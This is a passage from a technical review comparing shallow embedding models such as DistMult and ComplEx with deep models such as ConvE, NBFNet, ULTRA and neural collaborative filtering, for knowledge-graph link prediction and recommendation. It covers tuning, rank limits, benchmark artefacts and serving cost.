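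ER-MLP came 10th of 21 models on FB15k-237 and 15th on WN18RR. It beat DistMult on Kinships and on YAGO3-10, the largest graph. To save time, however, Ali and colleagues trained every model on YAGO3-10 with at most 50 sampled wrong answers per fact. On FB15k-237, DistMult did well only when they trained it with softmax cross-entropy against all entities, so this limit may have lowered its score on YAGO3-10.

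The NTN came 20th on FB15k-237 and last on WN18RR. On WN18RR it was 13 points behind a model that ignores the relation and only measures how close the two entities are. Its scores on FB15k-237 ranged from 0.03% to 20.3%, depending on the loss and other choices. Ranking the entities at random would give about 0.07%. At least some of these runs must have failed to train properly, because overfitting doesn't normally push a model below chance.

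ConvE could fail just as badly. With sampled wrong answers, its Hits@10 on FB15k-237 never exceeded 8.3%, compared with 49.2% when it trained against all entities. TuckER has no non-linear layer but shows the same pattern (5.4% against 52.9%), so ConvE's result isn't strong evidence that deep models are hard to train. DistMult reached 40.4% with sampled answers. ConvE and TuckER both have a large block of weights that all facts share, which may make them sensitive to this choice. Four of the seven combinations that Ruffinelli and colleagues tried with ConvE used all entities, which may be why its median trial scored so well.

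Ali and colleagues also reran models with the settings from the models' original papers. On FB15k, ConvE had an MRR of 0.755 and DistMult had 0.285. DistMult reached 0.798 with the settings that Kadlec and colleagues found, which is higher than both.

### Costly models and limited searches

Both searches are better evidence about ConvE than about deep models in general. Ruffinelli and colleagues left out all models that pass both entities through the network together, such as ConvKB, because training them took too much computation. ER-MLP and the NTN are also models of this kind. Ruffinelli and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether such models could match those that need less computation, and their results can't settle the question.

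A cap on tuning time can favour small models. Under a 24-hour cap, a model that trains in ten minutes can use all 100 trials, while one that needs four hours gets six. Giving every model the same number of trials isn't entirely neutral either, because ConvE has two dropout rates that the other models lack, so the trials cover its possible settings more thinly. The Kinships results fit this concern. The graph is so small that Ali and colleagues could run many trials for every model, and the NTN scored 93.6% on it, level with DistMult. But Kinships differs from the other graphs in many ways, so the extra trials may not be the reason.

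The limits also held back the shallow models. Ruffinelli and colleagues capped vectors at 512 numbers, and they list published results for much longer ones. A very large DistMult reached 0.357 on FB15k-237, and ComplEx with the cubed penalty reached 0.370 there and 0.490 on WN18RR. The search also missed good settings within the cap. In preliminary tests, they had found a ComplEx with vectors of length 100 that also scored 0.490 on WN18RR, well above the full search's 0.475.

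A search method that needed less computation ranked the models in much the same order. In *KGTuner*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) first tried settings on a sample containing 20% of the entities, with short vectors and small batches, and then tried the ten best on the full graph. ComplEx reached an MRR of 0.352 on FB15k-237, and ConvE reached 0.335. On ogbl-wikikg2, a much larger graph, DistMult's MRR rose from 0.373 to 0.484, even with vectors of 100 numbers instead of 500. They recommend against reversed copies, though earlier work found that these helped CP a lot.

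Zhang and colleagues suggest that ComplEx and similar models beat ConvE because they are more expressive, although deep models are usually assumed to be the more expressive ones. This has some support, since Lacroix and colleagues note that ComplEx can represent any table of facts if its vectors are long enough. Hidden layers can therefore add expressiveness only when the vectors are short. But being able to represent every table doesn't make a model good at predicting missing facts, so this explains why ConvE might not beat ComplEx, but not why it should do worse.

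A shallow model can also overfit while still ranking well. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) reports training ComplEx on FB15k-237 with settings recommended by an earlier project. MRR and Hits@10 looked good, but validation loss rose during training. The researchers retrained the model with new settings so that its scores could be used where their size matters, such as when accepting only predictions above a confidence threshold. The large searches described here all evaluated models by rank, so they would not have detected this problem.

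Recent comparisons still depend on the settings. In the 2026 experiment by Méroué and colleagues, ConvE beat DistMult by 0.012 on FB15k-237. Both models scored lower than they had in Ruffinelli and colleagues' results six years earlier, ConvE by 0.015 and DistMult by 0.031. In those earlier results, DistMult led by 0.004.

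## Deep models that beat tuned embeddings on knowledge graphs

Some neural models beat well-tuned embeddings at link prediction, most clearly graph networks that follow paths through the known facts. One such network, NBFNet, has an MRR of about 0.415 on FB15k-237 and 0.551 on WN18RR, while the best tuned ComplEx reaches 0.370 and 0.490. Most of the lead on WN18RR seems to come from looking up facts in the graph at prediction time, which embedding models can't do. Much of the lead on FB15k-237 depends on a quirk in how the benchmark was built. Adding non-linear layers at the output helps embedding models on some large graphs, but makes little difference on these two benchmarks.

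### What bilinear models can represent

Wang, Gemulla and Li (2017), in *On Multi-Relational Link Prediction with Bilinear Models*, call a model type universal if it can produce every possible ranking of entity pairs for every relation. Neither DistMult nor TransE is universal at any vector length. DistMult fails because it is symmetric. TransE fails because its score depends only on the relation when head and tail are the same entity, so if some people in a graph admire themselves and others don't, it gives them all the same score. RESCAL becomes universal when its vector length equals the number of entities, and ComplEx when its vector length equals the number of entities times the number of relations.

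The proof that RESCAL is universal is short. If each entity's vector has a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, multiplying a relation's matrix by the vectors of entities 3 and 7 gives the number in row 3, column 7, so the matrix can hold any table of scores. But this model can't predict missing facts, because every score is a separate number and training on one fact doesn't change the others. On FB15k-237 it would need 237 matrices of 14,541 × 14,541, or about 50 billion numbers, to store 272,115 training facts. Embedding models generalise because their vectors are short enough that facts have to share numbers, and universality doesn't show which missing facts a model with short vectors will get right.

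Wang and colleagues warn that a universal model may not be suitable in practice, and their experiments support this. RESCAL can represent everything that HolE, a more constrained bilinear model, can represent with embeddings of the same length. But HolE had an MRR of 0.502 on FB15k, and RESCAL only 0.381. They trained both with a margin loss, so better training might have narrowed the gap.

### The rank limit

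In practice, embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, far fewer than the number of entities. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* shows how this limits any model whose last step is an inner product with the candidate's embedding, including ConvE and CompGCN as well as the bilinear models. The network before that step, however deep, only produces a query vector of length d. In a table of scores with a row for each query and a column for each candidate, every row is therefore a weighted sum of the same d rows, so the table has rank at most d.

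Suppose the embeddings have one dimension (d = 1), the question is which languages a person speaks, and the embeddings of English, French and German are −1, 0 and 1. The network outputs a single number q, which is multiplied by each embedding to give scores of −q, 0 and q. German ranks first if q is positive, and English if q is negative. French can never rank first alone, and English and German can't both outrank it. Changing the embeddings doesn't help, because one language's embedding always lies between the other two or equals one of them.

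With two numbers per language, any language can come first, because we can place the languages around a circle and point the query vector at the one we want. Some sets of answers are still impossible. If four languages sit at the north, east, south and west of the circle, no query can rank both north and south above both east and west, because the scores of opposite points are always negatives of each other. Moving the four points only changes which set is impossible. Vectors of d numbers have the same problem whenever there are at least d + 2 candidates, so a model that could produce any ranking on FB15k-237 would need vectors of at least 14,540 numbers.

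An actual graph contains only some of these sets. If no question has more than c correct answers, vectors of length 2c + 1 are enough to rank every correct answer above every wrong one. If the candidates are spaced along a line, a polynomial of degree 2c can be positive at c chosen points and negative at all the others, and the query vector can hold its 2c + 1 coefficients. In FB15k-237, the question with the most correct answers has 4,364, which gives a length of 8,729. A better ordering of the candidates along the line cuts this to 1,185. For openbiolink, the larger biomedical graph, the length is 8,471 even with a good ordering. Shorter vectors may also be enough. Like universality, these results concern fitting known facts, which doesn't guarantee good predictions.

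### A mixture at the output

As a remedy, the researchers turn the query vector into several vectors, each through its own small two-layer network. Each new vector gives a softmax distribution over the candidates, and the model takes a weighted average of these distributions. In the language example, suppose the model gives equal weight to the distributions from q = 2 and q = −2. The first gives English, French and German probabilities of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, and the second gives the same probabilities in reverse order. The average is 0.44, 0.12 and 0.44, so English and German both outrank French. French still can't come first, so the mixture removes only some of the limits.

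The table shows MRR with and without a mixture of four, for 1,000-dimensional vectors. Hetionet and ogbl-biokg are biomedical graphs, like openbiolink.

| Graph | Entities | DistMult | DistMult with mixture | ComplEx | ComplEx with mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 0.331 | 0.311 | 0.317 | 0.314 |
| WN18RR | 40,943 | 0.438 | 0.435 | 0.460 | 0.439 |
| Hetionet | 45,158 | 0.288 | 0.312 | 0.292 | 0.303 |
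| ogbl-biokg | 93,773 | 0.801 | 0.837 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| openbiolink | 180,992 | 0.316 | 0.347 | 0.322 | 0.345 |

The mixture improves results on the three larger, denser graphs and slightly worsens them on the two standard benchmarks, which fits the theory. Scores on ogbl-biokg are high because each correct answer competes with only 500 preselected candidates. Training with the mixture takes about twice as long.

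Breaking the rank limit doesn't explain the whole gain. On ogbl-biokg, adding only one of the small networks, which left nothing to average, raised DistMult's MRR from 0.801 to 0.821. That is more than half of the improvement, and this version still has the rank limit. The extra non-linear layers may have helped, but so may the settings, because the researchers tuned the new output layer on this graph but based DistMult's settings on earlier studies.

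The mixture can also make results much worse. On WN18RR with 200-dimensional vectors, it cut DistMult's MRR from 0.421 to 0.129, with a standard deviation of 0.154 over three runs. The researchers think the losses on small graphs are due to overfitting, but with a spread that wide, it seems more likely that training sometimes fails.

ER-MLP has no final inner product, so it avoids the rank limit, but it is slow. In the same study, networks of this type took 50 to 931 times as long as DistMult to score candidates on FB15k-237.

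### Following paths through the graph

*Neural Bellman-Ford Networks* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced NBFNet, which has no entity embeddings and scores a candidate by the paths that connect it to the entity in the question.

In a simplified version with single numbers, suppose the question is Anna's nationality. The graph records that Anna was born in Boston, which is in the US, and that she works for a company based in the US. For this question, the links have weights of 0.9 (born in), 0.8 (located in), 0.5 (works for) and 0.4 (based in). Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results gives the US a score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.92.

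The number of paths grows exponentially with length, so listing them all would take too long. NBFNet instead adapts the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm. Anna starts with a value of 1 and every other entity with 0. In each round, every entity passes its value along its links. After one round Boston holds 0.9 and the company 0.5, and after two the US holds 0.92. NBFNet itself uses a vector of 32 numbers in place of each value, and a learned, non-linear combination in place of the plain sum of incoming values. It runs for six rounds, one per layer, and a small network then turns each entity's final vector into a score. The version with the highest MRR multiplies vectors along each link position by position, as DistMult does.

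The paths behind a prediction can be odd. For Oliver Hardy's nationality, one of the two most influential paths ran through R. Little, who had impersonated Hardy and whom the graph lists as American.

*A*Net* (2022) introduced a more efficient successor that passes messages through only part of the graph, with 16 times fewer messages and similar accuracy. The table compares the MRR of both networks and tuned embeddings. It also includes AnyBURL's rules, with a learned weight for each rule.

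| Model | Consults the graph when predicting | FB15k-237 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL, retuned | No | 0.357 | 0.467 |
| ComplEx, cubed penalty | No | 0.370 | 0.490 |
| AnyBURL rules, weighted | Yes | 0.360 | 0.504 |
| A*Net | Yes | 0.412 | 0.551 |
| NBFNet | Yes | 0.416 | 0.551 |

Some of the baselines in the original NBFNet comparison were weak. Zhu and colleagues copied the early, untuned scores for DistMult and ComplEx on FB15k-237, which made NBFNet's lead over them look like 0.17. They also listed a stronger bilinear model, LowFER, at 0.359. Against the tuned ComplEx, the lead is about 0.045 on FB15k-237 and 0.061 on WN18RR. NBFNet's freedom from the rank limit probably isn't why it wins, since breaking the limit didn't help DistMult or ComplEx on either graph.

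### Learning which answers to rule out

In *A\*Net and NBFNet Learn Negative Patterns on Knowledge Graphs*, Betz, Stelzner and colleagues (2024) estimate that about half of the networks' lead over the rules comes from giving wrong answers lower scores. On each benchmark, they found one pattern that the networks use to do this and that the rules can't express.

On FB15k-237, the pattern is an artefact of the filter that removes pairs with a direct link in the training data from the test set, so a candidate with a direct link to the entity in the question is always wrong. NBFNet learns this because, for each training fact, one of its training settings removes all other direct links between the two entities to push the network towards longer paths. Correct answers therefore never have a direct link during training, and the network learns to penalise candidates that do.

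With the setting off, NBFNet's MRR fell from 0.416 to 0.371, about the same as tuned ComplEx. Removing the directly linked candidates from that version's answers brought the score back to 0.415. Betz and colleagues also added a random direct link between the two entities of each test fact, which should reveal the answer. MRR then dropped to 0.287 with the setting on and rose to 0.454 with it off.

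Real graphs have no such filter, so this part of NBFNet's lead wouldn't carry over to them. The same deletion raised the rules' score from 0.360 to 0.385. If ComplEx gained as much, NBFNet would still lead it by about 0.02, but the study didn't test this.

The pattern on WN18RR is more useful. Each word in the training set has at most one hypernym, or broader term. When asked which word has "color" as its hypernym, a model can rule out every word that already has one. NBFNet seems to do this. Giving the correct answer a second, random hypernym cut NBFNet's MRR on these questions from 0.274 to 0.088. Someone filling gaps in WordNet would want a model to use this pattern, so NBFNet's advantage here is fair.

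A toy graph shows why embeddings struggle with such patterns. Betz and colleagues made a ring of 100 students, each following one other, then removed the link to Anna and tested whether models could predict who follows her. The answer is the only student who follows no one in the remaining graph. NBFNet ranked that student first in all ten runs, while ComplEx did no better than chance, with an MRR of 0.02. NBFNet uses the graph's existing links when it makes a prediction, but ComplEx uses only its learned vectors, and nothing in training makes them encode that a student's one link is missing.

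### One model for many graphs

NBFNet can handle new entities but not new relations, because it learns parameters for each relation. *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Galkin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduces ULTRA, which removes this restriction. ULTRA builds a second graph whose nodes are relations, and links two relations if they share an entity. For example, Boston can be the tail of "born in" and the head of "located in", so a tail-to-head link connects those two relations. The four link types are the same for every knowledge graph. One NBFNet runs on this second graph to produce a vector for each relation, and another uses those vectors to answer queries on the original graph. The whole model has only 177,000 parameters.

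Galkin and colleagues pretrained ULTRA on FB15k-237, WN18RR and CoDEx-Medium, then tested it on other graphs without further training. Its MRR averaged 0.395 over 40 graphs, compared with 0.344 for the best published model on each. But 27 of those graphs test models on entities they haven't seen in training, which ordinary embeddings can't handle. On the 13 where embeddings do work, ULTRA averaged 0.312 and the best published models 0.348. Fine-tuning ULTRA on each of these 13 graphs raised its average to 0.379. The published models were fairly strong baselines, and several were versions of ComplEx.

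Fine-tuned ULTRA averaged 0.407 on its three pretraining graphs, compared with 0.439 for the best published model on each graph. Those models were NBFNet on FB15k-237 and WN18RR, and a version of ComplEx on CoDEx-Medium. To give that average, ComplEx must have scored about 0.35 on CoDEx-Medium. Averaging this with the tuned ComplEx scores on the other two graphs gives about 0.40, so ULTRA roughly matches tuned ComplEx on these three graphs. ULTRA's main advantage is that it also works on new graphs.

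Later models mostly refine ULTRA, with modest gains. MOTIF, from *How Expressive are Knowledge Graph Foundation Models?* (2025), also models how three relations connect, which makes it more expressive. MOTIF and ULTRA each had the higher MRR on four of eight graphs with new entities and relations. *Boosting Knowledge Graph Foundation Models via Enhanced Negative Sampling* (2026) changed how ULTRA samples false examples. MRR changed by less than 0.01 on 19 of 25 graphs and rose by almost 0.04 on two.

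Pradel (2026), in *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary*, asked whether a special architecture is needed. He turned every fact into a node linked to its head, tail and relation. All graphs then have the same few types of node and link, so a standard graph network can process any of them. He trained one for 30 minutes on a single graph of 4,245 facts, and it averaged an MRR of 0.356 over 40 benchmarks with new entities, against 0.373 for ULTRA. On the 13 benchmarks least related to either model's training data, the two scored almost the same, at 0.361 and 0.362. How the graph is represented therefore seems to matter more than ULTRA's particular design.

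### Language models and the text they add

Language models can use the names and descriptions of entities and relations, and whatever they learned from their training text, while the other models here are given only anonymous nodes and links. FB15k-237 covers well-known people, films and places, so many of the test answers were probably in a large language model's training text. A high score on it could reflect memory as much as inference, so it is poor evidence that depth helps.

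Several systems use a language model to turn descriptions into embeddings. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* notes that many of these, including SimKGC, still end in an inner product, so the rank limit applies to them too.

Other systems add text to a graph network. *LLM as Prompter* (2024) uses a language model to help a network like ULTRA on graphs with little data. SEMMA (2025) adds a language model's embeddings of relation names to a design like ULTRA's. Pradel classes both separately from ULTRA because they use text as well as structure. Text isn't always available, and Galkin and colleagues point out that a model trained on general English may not suit graphs in other languages or specialised fields.

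A fairer test of language models against ComplEx or NBFNet would use facts newer than the language model's training data, or hide the entities' names.

### Depth or access to the graph?

The weighted rules are the most useful comparison because they use the graph but have no hidden layer. They score a candidate by adding up the weights of the rules that support it. When Betz and colleagues added an input for whether the candidate already has a hypernym, MRR on WN18RR rose from 0.504 to 0.525. With similar inputs for all relations, it reached 0.534, which covers nearly three-quarters of the gap between tuned ComplEx and NBFNet. On the ring of students, the extra input raised the rules' score from chance to perfect. So on WN18RR, access to the graph probably explains most of NBFNet's advantage.

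On FB15k-237, the rules still trail NBFNet by 0.03 after directly linked candidates are deleted, so access alone isn't enough. How the network combines paths matters a lot. Zhu and colleagues tried 12 combinations of methods for passing vectors along links and merging them, and MRR ranged from 0.297 to 0.415. DRUM, an older method that they describe as a special case of NBFNet with ordinary sums and products, scored 0.343, the same as retuned DistMult. However, DRUM may also differ from NBFNet in other ways, such as path length.

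NBFNet's MRR on FB15k-237 also rose with more layers, from 0.345 with two to 0.409 with four and 0.415 with six. But each layer also lets the network use paths one step longer, so the gain may come from longer paths rather than a more flexible function. A cleaner test would keep all six layers and remove the non-linear functions between them. Researchers have run that kind of test on graph networks that predict labels for nodes.

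## Dot product against multilayer perceptron in recommender systems

In recommender systems, a well-tuned dot product matches or outperforms the multilayer perceptron (MLP) that was meant to replace it. The comparison is simpler than on knowledge graphs because there is only one relation. Researchers tested the MLP on artificial data whose correct outputs were dot products. The MLP could learn to approximate the dot product, but needed a great deal of data. Learned formulas have since beaten dot products in some large systems, and the best documented of these build multiplication into the formula instead of relying on a network to learn it.

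### From a dot product to a network

Malitesta and Minervini (2024) point out in *Dot Product is All You Need* that recommendation is link prediction with a single relation. Users and items are the entities, and the model predicts missing "interacts with" links. They ran DistMult, CP and ComplEx unchanged on three recommendation datasets and found them competitive with models built for recommendation.

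The standard shallow recommender is matrix factorisation, which approximates the table of users and items by multiplying two much thinner tables. Each user gets a vector p, each item gets a vector q, and their dot product is the score:

f(p, q) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_d q_d

Suppose the first number measures science fiction and the second comedy. For a user with (2, 0.5), the dot product gives a serious science fiction film with (1.5, −1) a score of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and a comedy with (0, 2) a score of 1. In practice, training sets the numbers, and they rarely have such clear meanings. Many versions also add one number per user and one per item, so that a popular film can score well with everyone.

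He, Nie and colleagues (2017) argued in *Neural Collaborative Filtering* that the dot product is too rigid. In their example, three users already have positions in a two-dimensional space. A fourth user is most similar to the first, then the third, then the second, but placing the fourth vector closest to the first always leaves it nearer to the second than to the third. They acknowledged that longer vectors would solve the problem, but warned that these could overfit. However, vectors of four numbers can reproduce all six similarities between these users exactly, and the smallest models in their tests used vectors of eight.

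Neural collaborative filtering (NCF) instead concatenates the user and item vectors and passes them through an MLP, much as ER-MLP does with a triple. For vectors of 16 numbers, the hidden layers have 32, 16 and 8 units. On the Movielens film data, adding hidden layers raised Hits@10 for the largest models from 0.687 with one layer to 0.707 with four.

With no hidden layer it was only 0.453, the same as recommending the most popular films to everyone. Such a model scores a film by adding a weighted sum of the user's numbers to a weighted sum of the film's numbers. The user's part is the same for every film, so every user gets the same ranking.

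NeuMF gave He and colleagues their best results. It runs an MLP and a weighted dot product side by side, each with its own vectors, and combines their outputs. On average, it beat two existing versions of matrix factorisation by 4.5% and 4.9%.

### The 2020 rerun

The tests used two datasets in which every recorded action counts as positive, even a low film rating. Movielens has about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. Pinterest has 1.5 million pins, which record 55,187 users saving 9,916 images to boards. For each user, the model ranks the user's most recent item against 100 random ones that the user hasn't interacted with. A random ranking would put the recent item in the top ten about 10% of the time.

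Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, kept the data, the evaluation code, the loss and the method of sampling negative examples. They used a plain dot product with the extra number per user and item, and used validation data to tune the learning rate, the number of negatives, the penalty on large embeddings and the number of passes through the data. For the neural models they used published results, some from the original paper and some from Dacrema and colleagues' 2019 audit of many recommender papers.

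The table gives the best Hits@10 for each model and includes a replication by Anelli and Di Noia (2021), in *Reenvisioning the comparison between Neural Collaborative Filtering and Matrix Factorization*.

| Model | Who trained it | Movielens | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, three hidden layers | He and colleagues | 0.702 | 0.869 |
| NeuMF, random start | He and colleagues | 0.705 | 0.872 |
| NeuMF, pretrained | He and colleagues | 0.730 | 0.880 |
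| NeuMF | Dacrema and colleagues | 0.7093 | 0.8777 |
| NeuMF | Anelli and Di Noia | 0.6952 | 0.8704 |
| Dot product | Rendle and colleagues | 0.7294 | 0.8895 |
| Dot product | Anelli and Di Noia | 0.7310 | 0.8898 |

The dot product clearly beats the plain MLP. Its lead over NeuMF depends on whose figures we use. Rendle and colleagues highlight the audit's figures, which put the dot product ahead by 0.020 on Movielens and 0.012 on Pinterest. Against the original pretrained NeuMF, the dot product is level on Movielens, to within a handful of users, and still leads on Pinterest by about 500 users out of 55,187. It also leads on both datasets by NDCG, which gives more credit for higher ranks.

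The original neural figures are probably too high, because the audit found that they came from whichever training pass did best on the test set. But Rendle and colleagues tuned only the dot product, and they accept that a better set-up might improve the MLP and NeuMF. Their rerun therefore removes the evidence that the MLP is better, but doesn't show how good a well-tuned MLP could be. Hits@10 also doesn't measure some things that matter to users, such as how much of the catalogue is recommended and how varied the lists are. Anelli and Di Noia found that NCF did better on both.

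NeuMF's gain from pretraining may help explain why it loses. The network contains a dot product, yet it reached only 0.705 on Movielens when trained from a random start. When He and colleagues trained its two halves separately and then joined them, it reached 0.730. Only the starting point and the optimiser had changed, which suggests the network is hard to train. But joining two separately trained models is also a form of ensembling, as Rendle and colleagues note, and ensembling often helps even when the individual models trained well.

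### How extra weights can cancel a penalty

He and colleagues had also tested a near-copy of matrix factorisation, called GMF, and it did much worse than the dot product in the rerun. GMF gives each position a learned weight:

f(p, q) = w₁p₁q₁ + w₂p₂q₂ + … + w_d p_d q_d

The result then goes through a sigmoid, which doesn't change the ranking. This model is DistMult with a single relation. The weights add no expressiveness, because multiplying them into the user vectors gives an ordinary dot product with the same scores.

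The weights can do harm, however, if training penalises large embeddings but not large weights. For a single position with p = 2, q = 3 and w = 1, the score is 6 and the usual squared penalty is 4 + 9 = 13. Dividing p and q by 10 and multiplying w by 100 keeps the score at 100 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 but reduces the penalty to 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Training can make the penalty arbitrarily small in this way without changing any predictions, so the penalty no longer limits overfitting. It also pushes the embeddings towards zero and the weights towards infinity, which can make the arithmetic unstable. Penalising the weights too would fix this, since a weight of 100 would then add 10,000 to the penalty.

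Rendle and colleagues think GMF was poorly regularised, since longer vectors improved the dot product but not GMF. Xiangnan He and colleagues had already noticed that GMF overfitted at larger sizes. Weaker tuning could also explain part of the gap.

### Teaching an MLP to copy a dot product

Rendle and colleagues then tested how hard it is for an MLP to learn a dot product. They drew a random vector for each user and item, and labelled each user-item pair with the dot product of its vectors plus random noise. The MLP had to predict the label from the two vectors. It couldn't change the vectors, so it only had to learn the formula.

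They used up to 128,000 users with an average of 100 pairs each, and trained on 90% of the pairs, which gives 11.5 million training examples at the largest size. One test set contained the remaining pairs, and another contained entirely new vectors. They tried three widths of an MLP with three hidden layers. With vectors of length 128, the MLP of middle width has about 295,000 weights.

The researchers measured error as the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and label. They set the noise and the size of the vectors to match the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, so that the errors would be on a familiar scale. Always predicting zero gives an RMSE of 1.13, while the exact dot product gives 0.85, which is due entirely to the noise. Netflix contestants took about a year to lower the RMSE from 0.8712 to 0.8616, so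 the researchers treated a difference of 0.01 as very large.

With vectors of length 128 and 128,000 users, the MLP's RMSE was still more than 0.02 above the dot product's. The MLP had learned most of the function, since its RMSE of 0.87 was much closer to 0.85 than to 1.13. But the noise in the labels makes the remaining error look smaller than it is. At an RMSE of 0.87, the MLP typically missed the true dot product by about 0.19, when the dot products themselves have a typical size of 0.74.

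With enough data and wide enough layers, the MLP could approximate the dot product well, even on new vectors. The data required grew roughly as d/ε raised to a power between 1 and 2, where d is the length of the vectors and ε is the acceptable error. Doubling d therefore takes two to four times as much data.

### Why a product is hard to learn

Like ER-MLP, this MLP can only approximate a product of two inputs. One way is to build the product out of squares:

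pq = ((p + q)² − (p − q)²) / 4

The product pq equals ((p + q)² − (p − q)²) / 4, so for p = 3 and q = 2 it is (25 − 1) / 4 = 6. A layer can compute p + q and p − q exactly, and ReLU units can then approximate each square with connected straight line segments. If the segments meet the curve at whole numbers and p and q are both 0.75, the sum is 1.5, where the approximation gives 2.5 instead of 2.25, and the difference is 0, where it is exact. The network therefore returns 2.5 / 4 = 0.625 instead of 0.5625. Halving the length of the segments cuts the largest error in each square to a quarter, but takes more units.

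An MLP can approximate a dot product as closely as we like, but it starts from random weights and has to learn the operation from examples, including which positions in the user's vector pair with which positions in the item's vector. With vectors of length 128, there are 16,384 possible pairs, and only the 128 that join matching positions matter. Matrix factorisation has those pairs built in. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (2019) argues that a network needs fewer examples when its structure matches the task, and proves a version of this under simplifying assumptions.

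Rendle and colleagues cite a theoretical result that on the order of d⁴/ε² steps are enough to learn a dot product with error ε, though training may need far fewer. *Global Attention Improves Graph Networks Generalization* (2020) uses a different result, which bounds the number of examples that very wide networks with one hidden layer need to learn sums of squares. Applied to the identity above, this bound grows only as d/ε². The first result counts steps and the second counts examples, and they rest on different assumptions. Neither proves that a dot product must be hard to learn, and the experiment is better evidence of that difficulty.

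Of the three explanations for why deep models lose, the synthetic test best supports unneeded expressiveness. The MLP can represent many functions when the task needs only one, and it takes a lot of data to rule out the others. Rendle and colleagues report only test errors, so we can't tell whether this leads to overfitting or to training difficulty. An error that shrinks with more data suggests overfitting, here to the noise in the labels, but more data can also mean more training steps. The MLP also needed wide layers to do well, which would be odd if surplus weights were the main problem.

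A real recommender also differs from the test in that it learns the vectors together with the MLP. The MLP then doesn't have to imitate a dot product, since the vectors can adapt to whatever formula it learns.

The 2017 paper has some evidence from real data that points to overfitting. With the smallest models on MovieLens, the MLP had a lower training loss than GMF, although its vectors were twice as long. NeuMF had the lowest training loss, which kept falling after ten passes through the data while the recommendations got worse.

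### When each model should win

Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering*, replied with a theoretical comparison and concluded that neither formula is better in general.

They first compared what the two models can express when their vectors and layers are infinitely wide. In that limit, a trained model predicts a new pair from its similarity to the training pairs. For both models, the similarity between two different pairs is

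a + b × [same item] + c × [same user]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. Matrix factorisation has a = 0 and b = c = 1. The MLP has a = 0.32 and b = c = 0.34. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have similar expressive power, so any difference in performance must come from somewhere else.

This limit is very unlike a working recommender, though. The similarities for a new pair add up to a constant plus one term that depends only on the item and another that depends only on the user. Every user would then get the same ranking of the films they haven't seen, as with the MLP that had no hidden layer. The two models are alike here partly because neither can personalise its recommendations.

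Their second result, about which solution training reaches, is more relevant. A large enough model can fit the training data perfectly in many ways. Under certain conditions, gradient descent tends towards solutions that separate positive from negative pairs with the smallest norm, a measure of overall size. For matrix factorisation, this is the nuclear norm of the table of scores, which favours tables that a few patterns can describe. For the MLP, it is the ordinary norm of all the weights and vectors. So the two models can fit the same data and still make different predictions about new pairs.

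Xu and colleagues then derived upper limits on the test error in two settings. In the transductive setting, the test pairs are randomly held-out cells of a fixed table of users and items. The part of the limit due to model complexity is inversely proportional to the number of training pairs for matrix factorisation, but only to the square root of that number for the MLP. With 100 times as much data, it falls to a hundredth of its value for matrix factorisation and to a tenth for the MLP. This favours matrix factorisation, as long as the norms don't grow too much as the data grows.

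The inductive setting treats user-item pairs as independent samples from a stream. Users mostly interact with items the system chose to show them, but the test measures how well the model would do if every pair were equally likely to appear. In this setting, the error bound for matrix factorisation grows with the number of users and items and the MLP's doesn't, so the MLP should do better. In both settings, a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

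The experiments agreed with the theory. They used a smaller MovieLens dataset with 100,000 ratings, and ranked every film for each user because samples of 100 can give misleading results. In the transductive test, matrix factorisation beat the MLP on every ranking measure as the training loss approached zero. The MLP therefore fitted the training data but generalised less well. The network was small, though, with vectors of length 32 and one hidden layer of 16 units.

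The inductive test simulated which films users saw and clicked on. The MLP won with more weight on user-film pairs where the user was unlikely to see the film, which corrects for the system's choice of which films to show. Without this correction, the comparison was unstable. The correction requires the probability that a user sees each item, which is often unknown in real systems, and it fails completely if the system never shows some items to some users.

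The 2017 and 2020 tests on MovieLens and Pinterest are closer to the transductive setting, so the theory predicts the dot product's good results on them.

### Serving cost

A recommender may have only a few milliseconds to search millions of items. A dot product of two vectors of length d takes d multiplications per item, while the number for an MLP grows with d². With d = 128 and the original layer sizes, the dot product takes 128 multiplications per item and the MLP takes about 106,000.

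Dot products also allow approximate nearest-neighbour search, which organises the item vectors in advance so that the system only has to compare the user's vector with the most promising ones. In 2020 Rendle and colleagues knew of no equivalent for MLPs and considered them too computationally demanding for real-time search.

Deep networks can also use dot products, so this isn't an argument against them in general. Many image classifiers and language models use many layers to build a vector, then take its dot product with a vector for each class or word. In a two-tower recommender, one network builds the user's vector, another builds the item's, and a dot product usually compares them. ConvE also ends in a dot product.

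### Learned formulas that beat the dot product

*Retrieval with Learned Similarities* (Ding and Zhai, 2024) improved on a single dot product by combining several. Its model, a mixture of logits, gives each user and item several vectors, takes dot products between them, and averages the results with weights from a small network. Suppose one dot product gives a film 0.9 for its genre and another gives it 0.1 for its language. The film might score 0.26 for a viewer who cares mostly about language, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.74 for one who cares mostly about genre, with the weights reversed.

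Because the weights depend on both the user and the item, the mixture avoids the rank limit of a single dot product. Ding and Zhai prove that a mixture of only two dot products can approximate any table of scores as closely as desired. However, they choose the weights in their proof separately for every cell, and a real network would have to learn them. They note that training may need more than two dot products.

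They tested the mixture with SASRec and HSTU, two networks that build a user's vector from the items in the user's history. The table compares Hits@10 for the mixture and for a single dot product between vectors scaled to length 1.

| Dataset | Items | SASRec, dot product | SASRec, mixture | HSTU, dot product | HSTU, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movielens 1M | 3,649 | 0.282 | 0.304 | 0.333 | 0.347 |
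| Movielens 20M | 24,186 | 0.288 | 0.310 | 0.356 | 0.370 |
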